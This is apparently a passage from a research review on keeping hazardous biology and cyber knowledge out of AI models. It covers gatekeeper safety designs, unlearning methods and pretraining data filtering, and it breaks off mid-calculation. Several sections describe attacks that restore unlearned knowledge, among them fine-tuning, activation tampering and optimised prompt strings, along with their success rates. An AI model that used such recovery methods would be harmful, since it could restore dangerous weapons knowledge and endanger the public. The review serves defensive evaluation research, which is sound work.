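The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published its founding thesis in February 2024. He proposed a "gatekeeper", an arrangement in which AI systems help people build a world model and a specification, and an autonomous AI may operate only once it has been proved to stay within them. One sample specification required a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI would harm anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

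Dalrymple never planned to write the world models entirely by hand. He argued that the language for describing the world "cannot be hard-coded by humans", as the pioneers of AI had imagined it could be, because the world's complexity is endless. The programme would develop a framework in which people and AI assistants could define new vocabularies as they needed them, and human experts would audit every change. Dalrymple also looked for early applications in areas that scientists already understood in principle, such as balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains, where the main difficulty was the number of interacting parts.

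In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the competition to fund the programme's machine-learning work. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team.

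ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan rested partly on the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that recent progress had falsified it. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems that people choose to put behind it. Any attempt to restrict what AI systems know has a similar limit, since leaving hazardous knowledge out of the hospital's assistant doesn't stop an attacker who can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

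Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a second thesis in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to attacks. She cites an American defence programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have taken far more work as systems grew, and Ammann hopes AI will change this. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

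Software suits formal modelling unusually well because a program's text specifies what the program does. The text doesn't cover what the hardware or an attacker might do, so the modeller has to make assumptions, which can have gaps like those in the robot's list of facts. Ammann warns in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against" and its assumptions, and that both remain hard to get right for a real system.

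ARIA's change of course is weak evidence against hand-built models, because the programme never intended to rely on them. The change reflects how quickly general-purpose AI improved and spread. ARIA also hasn't tested whether an AI with a restricted world model continues to lack the knowledge its builders left out.

### World models written by language models

If people can't write large world models by hand, language models might write them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a language model write probabilistic programs, which include uncertain quantities. For an epidemic, the program might contain a contact rate, a chance of infection per contact and a recovery time, each with a range of plausible values. Running it many times would show how likely various outcomes are. People could read and correct the program. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this approach to reach Level 2 or 3, and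 possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. They see predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges.

The language model probably contains a lot of information about viruses, but much of it doesn't have to pass into the program. A program that represents infectiousness as a single number contains nothing about the genes responsible for it, regardless of what information the language model contains. In this respect a machine-written model is like a hand-written one, and an auditor can check its vocabulary in the same way.

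Some knowledge still reaches the world model, however. The writer has to choose which quantities to include and what values to give them, and these choices carry information about what is important. Probabilistic programs can also include learned neural components, which an auditor can't simply read. And if the language model stays connected so that it can revise the program, the system still contains all of the language model's knowledge. No published study seems to have measured how much hazardous knowledge reaches a world model in any of these ways.

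How much people should trust the program also depends on who or what wrote it. As Wang and colleagues explain, a physics-based simulator may come with explicit assumptions about when it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its training data and how well it generalises. A machine-written program can look like a physics-based simulator even though its equations came from a learned model's guesses.

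Dalrymple and colleagues also propose restricting what one AI system in their framework, which would search for proofs, learns. It would train only on mathematics and computer science and interact only with a program that checks proofs, so it would have no significant knowledge of the outside world and less scope to seek power. This drastic form of data filtering seems workable because a system that searches for proofs doesn't need to know about people or viruses. But they plan to build the system from large language models, which usually already have general knowledge, so the restriction would fail unless developers trained those models on equally narrow text. Computer science also includes computer security, so the restriction would do less to prevent cyberattacks than biological attacks.

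### Scientist AI and the representation of statements

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has since developed a proposal that doesn't depend on keeping hazardous knowledge out of the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, whose central part, the Predictor, would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed collection of data. The Predictor could contain knowledge about deception, weapons and power-seeking. The researchers hope it would only make predictions about these subjects and have no goals of its own.

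The proposal depends on how the training data represent statements. Suppose somebody writes online that a certain drug cures influenza. An ordinary language model learns to produce text like this. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the data would record that a particular person made the claim on a particular date. That the drug cures influenza would be a separate statement, and the Predictor would have to estimate its probability. Similarly, the Predictor would use a text in which someone plots to deceive a colleague as evidence about people rather than as text to imitate. Bengio and colleagues describe what this conversion must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm.

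Training would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm on purpose, and that very few possible predictors make such errors. Under their assumptions,

$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor} \le C \times R$$

They group possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are only illustrative, and it is still uncertain whether C and R are small enough in a real system.

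The design addresses unwanted conduct by the AI but leaves much of the misuse problem unaddressed. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate use of an honest Predictor to do harm. They also leave open whether the training data contain enough information for the Predictor to recognise the relevant hazards. The Predictor also serves as a guardrail, withholding an answer when it estimates that giving it would be too dangerous. Filtering out hazardous knowledge could make that estimate worse, so this learned system may have the same problem as the checker.

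### Curated models and the missing comparison

Developers can also limit a neural network by training it from scratch on data they made for one narrow purpose. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, did this with Mini-Enedina, a language model of 37.5 million parameters that analyses how rotating shafts bend and wear out under load. They generated 60,000 problems in Portuguese, each with program code and a numerical solution, and trained the model only on those that passed several checks against known physics, with no ordinary text from the internet.

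On 6,000 new problems of the same kind, all of Mini-Enedina's answers had the right structure and passed an automated check of their numbers. Its perplexity was between 1.08 and 1.09, where 1 would mean it predicted every piece of text with certainty. Leitão Filho and colleagues point out that the low perplexity partly reflects predictable code and formatting. On the hardest problems, the model stopped in the right place only 85% of the time.

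When asked about history, literature or general physics, Mini-Enedina repeated itself and produced nothing coherent. Its ignorance is convincing, but it comes from the loss of nearly all general ability, including the ability to say that a question is outside its field. The experiment also didn't test whether the model could be taught anything else, so it doesn't show how durable the ignorance is. A hospital assistant would need to be much broader to answer a technician's questions.

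Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare Mini-Enedina with a general model fine-tuned on the same 60,000 problems. It is therefore unclear whether leaving out everything else made Mini-Enedina better at engineering. They also had no engineers assess the answers.

No published study appears to compare a hand-built world model with a filtered or unlearned neural network on the same task. This may be partly because the two are rarely used for the same tasks. Hand-built models control aircraft and simulate epidemics, while researchers test filtering and unlearning on language models that answer questions about almost anything. Claims that built-in omission is more durable than filtering, or reduces ability more, are therefore based on arguments and on separate evidence from very different systems.

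## Tests of whether unlearning removes knowledge

Suppose the hospital's developer discovers after training that the assistant can answer detailed questions about making a virus more dangerous. Unlearning suits a hazard found this late because it needs only a short period of further training, not a second pretraining run. It also needs far less labelling. The standard methods tested in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. The developer can also keep the original model. Li and colleagues suggest offering it to approved users, such as virology researchers, while everyone else gets the unlearned version.

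Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly restored supposedly unlearned knowledge with a little further training. This suggests that common unlearning methods hide knowledge but leave most of it in the weights.

### How the main methods work

Most unlearning methods use a forget set of text on the hazardous topic, or a proxy for it, and a retain set of text covering what the model should keep. Training minimises the sum of two terms, one for each set. In gradient difference, the simplest version, the forget term makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, and the retain term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. A model can always get worse at predicting a text, so the forget term can wreck the model if training continues too long. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler variant in which the forget term has less effect as the model assigns the forget text a lower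 probability.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed, works on a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. Let h(x) be the activations of the changed model at a chosen layer for a text x, and h₀(x) those of the original model. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{forget}}\,\|h(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{retain}}\,\|h(x)-h_0(x)\|^2$$

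The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction u, scaled by c, so that later layers receive noise instead of usable information. The second term, with weight α, keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. Neither term refers to where the model stores its facts. In an earlier form of the method, called CUT, the direction was meaningful instead of random. Li and colleagues computed it by taking the activations for a prompt describing a novice in the subject and subtracting those for a prompt describing an expert.

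Entropy maximisation works on the model's outputs. Entropy is highest when a probability distribution is even, so the first term trains the model to give every possible next word the same probability when it reads forget text. This goes beyond ignorance of the subject, since a person who knows no virology can still guess which words are likely to come next in an English sentence. The second term is again ordinary training on the retain set.

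Circuit breaking began in 2024 as a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals. It penalises any similarity between the changed model's activations on harmful text and the original model's, until the two point in unrelated directions. A second term preserves activations on harmless text, as in RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method called MLP Breaking, which applies the penalty in the parts of the network where factual knowledge is thought to be stored.

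Developers can combine circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. During training, a second process disturbs the model's activations in whatever way is most likely to bring back the harmful output, and the model learns to withhold that output anyway. This trains the model against attacks on its activations, but not against attacks that change its weights.

### What a low score leaves open

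The first results looked good. Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They also trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. In a test on a larger model, an automated search found a jailbreak for the original version in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500. Li and colleagues concluded that CUT did more than hide the knowledge superficially.

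But these checks examine a model's outputs and activations, whereas its knowledge is stored in its weights. If unlearning scrambles the activations at one layer, an answer can't reach the output or a probe, even though the weights that store it are intact. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes fail on RMU models that people have nevertheless jailbroken.

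RMU models handle the forbidden topic so badly that they show signs of scrambling. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. RMU multiplied perplexity by roughly 10,000 on hazardous text and left it unchanged on general text. A model that had never studied virology would surely have lower perplexity on hazardous text than the RMU models did.

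Lee and colleagues showed that a model's outputs can't establish whether unlearning has removed knowledge, because a model can behave as if it lacks knowledge that remains in its weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they afterwards taught both models Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same with multiplication and division in models trained on arithmetic.

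### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger begin with a definition of removal. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the fact is really gone, the weights after unlearning should look no different from those of a model built in a world where the other year was correct. In symbols, Y is the right answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and removal means

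$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model has and that don't help anyone guess each other.
2. Split them at random into two sets, T and V, and apply unlearning to both.
3. Retrain the model on T.
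4. Test it on V.

Retraining on T shouldn't teach the model anything about V, because the facts are independent. If the model can answer questions about V again after retraining, the answers were still in its weights after unlearning. The idea is that unlearning often gives a model a general tendency to withhold a kind of fact, and retraining on some of those facts undoes the tendency for all of them.

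Most of the experiments used Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Three sets of facts came from its pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. In the main results, they counted only runs that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. They report a recovery rate:

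$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone earns some credit. If the original model scored 65%, a model with no knowledge would score 25% by guessing and have a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is still four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the dates until accuracy on other knowledge had dropped to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

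The researchers also checked that the test could detect knowledge known to be present. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only half of its layers, then applied unlearning to the other half, so the birthdays had to remain in the weights. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining.

Deeb and Roger got a different result in a separate experiment, where they fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays and then applied unlearning in the normal way. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed most of the information.

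The birthday result was nearly missed because of an error in the dataset. As Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, the first version listed some names twice with different birthdays, and retraining on that version did recover the facts. A reviewer's comments led to the discovery of the error. Roger concludes that tests on facts added by fine-tuning, which are common in this field, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. This conclusion rests on a single dataset, but it matters for hazardous knowledge because models usually acquire such knowledge in pretraining.

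### Other ways of bringing knowledge back

Researchers have also recovered knowledge without using any of the forgotten facts. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, retrained an RMU model on a handful of examples from outside the forget set. Its biology score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The model regained the answers to roughly 400 questions, more than a handful of examples could contain. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) likewise found that retraining on harmless data restored knowledge that RMU and an older method had suppressed. A hospital could accidentally restore such knowledge by fine-tuning its assistant on radiology reports.

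Changing the internal activations of an RMU model worked at least as well. Shankar and colleagues report that it raised the biology score to 64.7%, marginally above the original. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven kinds of attack, five on the model's inputs and six on the model itself. Every unlearning method tested failed against at least one attack, and fine-tuning attacks were especially effective.

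Xiao and colleagues later repeated the Deeb and Roger test on a newer Llama model and found that, for RMU, the amount of recovery varied with the subject.

| Recovery test on RMU | Knowledge | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated retraining (Łucki and colleagues) | Biology | 64.4% | 29.9% | 62.4% |
| Changed activations (Shankar and colleagues) | Biology | 64.4% | 29.9% | 64.7% |
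| Retraining on other forgotten facts (Xiao and colleagues) | Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Retraining on other forgotten facts (Xiao and colleagues) | Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Retraining on other forgotten facts (Xiao and colleagues) | Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |

### Doubts about the tests

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that these tests can make unlearning look less effective than it is, because a test may put knowledge into a model and then count it as recovered. They took a model released before a set of questions about invented authors was written, and trained it on the questions about some of those authors. It then answered questions about the other authors more accurately, although it couldn't have known anything about them, so the questions must share patterns that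 help a model guess.

An optimised prompt can also supply the answers itself. One such attack had raised an RMU model's biology score to about 54%. Feng and colleagues estimate that this many correct answers contain about 1,430 bits of information, and that the attack's string could hold about 1,500. To show that this can happen in practice, they optimised a string on a copy of a small model that had memorised the answers. Adding the string to the questions raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

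The answer format also makes a large difference. Under the same attack, the RMU model scored 53.9% when it chose among the letters A to D, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Somebody who wants help with a weapon needs written answers, so the lower figure seems more relevant to misuse. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit how much information a test can inject and test models in the ways people will use them.

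Deeb and Roger chose independent facts to avoid re-teaching, and the invented birthdays confirm that this worked for that dataset. The biology questions are harder to defend, because a model retrained on multiple-choice questions could learn to choose the longest answer without regaining any facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer is enough to score 46%. RMU's 49.8% in the table looks much less impressive beside that score, although Xiao and colleagues used a filtered set of questions on which this strategy may work less well. The strategy can't explain the results on dates, where the answers are all the same length and retraining restored RMU's accuracy nearly to its level before unlearning.

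Ataee and Triantafillou also point out that some apparent recovery happens only because further training repairs a general ability to answer questions that unlearning had damaged. In their tests, the methods that looked best before retraining also tended to show the most recovery after it. Deeb and Roger's 5% limit on lost accuracy partly guards against this problem, but a model can keep its general abilities and still be damaged on one topic.

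Feng and colleagues describe the retraining of the RMU model on unrelated data as evidence of fairly weak unlearning. They don't claim that unlearning works, and they tested only a few methods. Their criticism makes the exact recovery figures doubtful, but it gives little reason to think that RMU removes what a model learned in pretraining.

### Distilling an unlearned model

If unlearning leaves knowledge in a model's weights, a developer can train a new model from fresh weights. In distillation, a new "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing "teacher". Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers and gave the students random starting weights, so the students could learn only what the teachers' outputs still contained.

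The students relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, far more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on perfectly filtered data. How well a student resisted relearning depended heavily on its teacher. In arithmetic, entropy maximisation produced a teacher that got 80% of additions and subtractions right and 1.3% of multiplications and divisions. The RMU teacher got 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well.

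Training a student from scratch gives up the main attraction of unlearning, its low cost. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. Raising α made the student more resistant to relearning but also more expensive to repair. At the strongest setting, it matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, at 60% to 80% of the compute. That is still a big training run. For a company that was going to distil its model anyway, perhaps to make a cheaper version, the extra cost would be small.

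The evidence is weaker for realistic knowledge. On WMDP, with an open model of 2 billion parameters, the method slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity. But MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar compromise between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% of the amount used in the model's original pretraining. They may be right, but the subjects also differ. Korean made up half of the first model's training data and is easy to tell apart from English, whereas hazardous biology is a small part of a subject the model is supposed to still know.

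### Attempts at durable unlearning in 2026

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along a large number of others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the first kind, the dominant components. Retraining on related text restores these first. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

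$$1-e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T the amount of retraining and c a constant. If one direction has a hundred times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

They therefore remove the dominant components from the calculation, so that unlearning acts mainly on the minor ones. They also use a 2025 technique called collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which filters dominant directions out of each weight update. Each cell below gives the score after unlearning and then after retraining on other forgotten facts.

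| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| RMU with minor components | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor components | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

The method in the last row improves greatly on anything from 2024, and it lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point. Minor components account for only part of the improvement. They make hardly any difference when added to RMU alone, and CIR accounts for most of the gain in biology.

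Other recent papers also report less recovery. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), retraining raised the biology score of a model unlearned with NPO from 26% to as much as 63%. With the paper's added protection, the score after the same retraining was 36%. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that reduced recovery after both harmful and harmless retraining. It also left the models better able to learn a new, unrelated task, which would matter to a hospital adapting its assistant. However, methods that resist relearning can lower a model's general performance more. When *SAUL* (2026) compared methods that all brought WMDP scores down to about 25%, one designed to resist relearning scored 41% on MMLU, while the others scored about 54%.

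Resistance to retraining is hard to interpret. The Deeb and Roger test uses retraining to reveal what knowledge remains in a model, so a method that makes retraining less effective also makes the test less informative. Roger gives the example of a model that seems to have forgotten something unless the prompt includes a password. If that model also resisted fine-tuning, the test would not detect the knowledge, even though it would still be in the weights.

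The best biology result may be an example of this. If choosing the longest answer still works on the questions Xiao and colleagues used, a model that had lost every fact but could learn normally should learn to do this during retraining and score well above 25%. Their model scored 26.4%, so it may have become bad at learning from this kind of question.

There is little reason to trust earlier defences against fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested one called RepNoise and, after searching more thoroughly for an effective way to retrain the model, recovered as much accuracy as they did by fine-tuning the original model. Roger considers it hopeless to make a model resist fine-tuning by an attacker who has the weights and decent resources.

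One way to avoid the problem is to examine the weights. Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, propose monitoring the traces that a concept leaves in a model's parameters, as well as testing the model's behaviour. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* studies unlearning in a two-layer network small enough for researchers to read its stored knowledge directly, which nobody can yet do for a whole language model.

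Ataee and Triantafillou's TRIAGE is a step towards a common standard. It measures how much unlearning changes the model's sensitivity to its parameters on hazardous, neighbouring and general text. They tested twelve methods and found that those with similar forgetting scores had often changed the model in very different ways. On one Llama model, three of the methods had changed almost nothing by this measure. The results also varied between models, so developers can't assume that a method that worked on a published model will work on theirs. They acknowledge that a large change doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone.

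Researchers also disagree about how much proof a developer needs. Shankar and colleagues argue that for hazardous knowledge, the only meaningful defence is a model equivalent to one that never saw the material. Deeb and Roger accept that making the knowledge hard enough to reach may suffice. The lower standard seems reasonable for a hospital that keeps its assistant on its own servers and doesn't let users fine-tune it. Once the weights are public, an unlearning method has to withstand every later attempt at retraining, including techniques invented after the developer tested it.

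## Pretraining experiments with filtered text

Data filtering can be tested more cleanly than unlearning, where the model starts with the knowledge and the tester has to work out how much is left. Researchers train two models with the same design, settings and amount of text, but remove the hazardous documents from the training data of only one. Any difference between the two models should then come from the missing documents.

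Comparing finished models from different companies can't isolate the effect of a filter, because those models also differ in size, data and training. The unfiltered twin also gives a recovery test a clear end point, since an attacker has undone the filter once the filtered model does as well as its twin. Twin models are therefore the strongest design available for finding out what filtering does, but repeated pretraining is expensive. The pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in 2026, took place under a $476,000 computing contract.

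Filtering can also create differences unrelated to the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues had less text left after filtering, so they trained the filtered models on a little of it twice, until every model had been trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A filter might also remove biology exam questions, and the filtered model might then score badly only because its training text contained few exams of that kind. To check this, the team trained both twins further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained blocked terms. Each twin's score on the biology questions rose by about two percentage points, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

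### The filter and the models in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from 24,453 scientific papers that Li and colleagues had collected as examples of proxy knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers. The team kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

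In the first stage, a program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks because they didn't contain enough of them. In the second stage, a small neural network read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain proxy knowledge. The team set a very cautious threshold, removing a document if the estimate for any part of it was above about 1%. Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much compute as training one model. This figure is low because searching for words takes little compute and the neural network reads less than a tenth of the documents.

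The team compared two versions:

- **Strong filter:** This version skips the neural network and removes every document that the blocklist catches. That was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase of training, which covered 50 billion tokens and had a larger share of scientific papers and exam-style questions.
- **Weak filter:** This version is identical until the final phase, where the neural network has the last word. It removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase. The team replaced them with documents that the network had approved, so that the model still read about as much science.

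The blocklist is broad. A random sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which a hospital assistant could hardly do without. The strong filter therefore removes a lot of harmless text along with the proxy knowledge. Even so, the filtered models kept most of their general ability:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy biology, 868 harder multiple-choice questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
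| Proxy biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that remaining advantage may come from exam technique, even though easily guessed questions had been removed.

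The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, but differences of a point or two between these models probably mean little. The weak filter raised the LAMBADA score by seven points, and there is no reason to expect a virology filter to improve reading comprehension. The MMLU drop could still be a real effect of the filter, since MMLU includes biology and virology.

The unfiltered model was also weak at biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full set of biology questions and spent the rest of their budget on filters. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the 868 harder questions. The filter therefore had a modest amount of knowledge to keep out, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would work for a model that learned much more from the same documents.

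### Resistance to further training

In the main recovery test, O'Brien and colleagues simulated an attacker by training each model on the proxy papers, going through the collection twice. The training used 305 million tokens and took 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The filtered models still scored low on the proxy questions at the end. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

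The attack by O'Brien and colleagues was larger than any earlier test of this kind. Counting repeats, it processed 160,000 examples, at 16 per step, while the largest earlier attacks they list processed 64,000. Deeb and Roger ran at most 1,570 steps with four examples in each. Some of the earlier attacks succeeded well before they ended, so these figures don't measure how long the defences lasted.

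The team also retrained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. As in other tests of unlearning, most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights after circuit breaking, whereas the filtered models had nothing comparable to recover. This is good evidence that filtering and unlearning affect a model's knowledge in different ways. A hospital that retrained a filtered model on radiology reports would be unlikely to undo the filtering by accident.

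Circuit breaking did better in several other tests. It brought multiple-choice scores lower than filtering did, and it held up better when the prompt contained 16 solved examples. Combined with latent adversarial training, it gave better protection against attacks on the model's activations in the multiple-choice format. Circuit breaking also made it harder for a model to use hazardous information in the prompt, something filtering can't do. Filtering did better when models rated each answer separately, and against attacks that placed an optimised string of text before the question.

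A developer can combine filtering with circuit breaking, because filtering happens before training and circuit breaking works on a finished model. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, models with both defences resisted the widest range of attacks. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant text in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their main result is enough to secure an open model. They write that this much fine-tuning "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the chips, code and expertise, and can run a few thousand more for very little money. The researchers hope that attackers will instead be limited by data. Their own attack used a ready-made collection of papers from the expensive WMDP project. Genuinely hazardous text might be harder to assemble, though they note that nobody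 understands well how the effort of building such a collection relates to its effect on a model.

This hope seems reasonable if an attacker needs broad expertise, but less so if they need help with a single problem, since a much smaller collection of text might be enough. A recovery test also shows only that particular attacks failed, and a more skilful attacker might need less text than the researchers used.

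### An attempt to add false facts

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether training a filtered model on false information would make it even harder to retrain than filtering alone. They had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the proxy papers in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms so that the text was wrong but would look plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced the content with jumbled school-level facts about cells. The team then mixed the false papers into the last phase of training for models with the strong filter.

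The false papers slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. In the other tests, they often raised the models' proxy scores. O'Brien and colleagues found this surprising, because false biology shouldn't teach a model true biology. They suspect that the papers familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess answers. Each paper also contained its own errors, so the models probably never learned a consistent false account that would compete with the true one.

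An earlier experiment at the AI company Anthropic succeeded in implanting false beliefs, so the idea may still work with more carefully planned documents. However, a hospital assistant that holds a false belief about a virus may give a technician wrong advice, while one that lacks the fact can admit it.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Anthropic reported a similar experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, with a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) first compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. The method that needed the least computation searched for the names of dangerous items. The one that needed the most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model, to judge each document against written rules. Another method used a "canary",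 a copy of a model trained on harmful text, and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than the ordinary model did.

The team had no labelled documents for testing these methods, so they used language models to write some. They compared most of the methods by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier catches most harmful documents and raises few false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, and a much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all the training data would have cost too much, so they used the smaller model instead.

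Chen and colleagues also tried having the large model double-check the small model's decisions. Unexpectedly, the AI system trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on harmful questions than an otherwise identical system trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they had used to compare the classifiers. A filter tested only on examples written by a language model may therefore perform worse than expected on real data.

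For the main experiment, the team drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so that both twins trained on the same number of examples. With the best filter, accuracy on the WMDP benchmark fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing scores 25%, so the unfiltered model's advantage was 8.7 points and the filtered model's was 5.8:

$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

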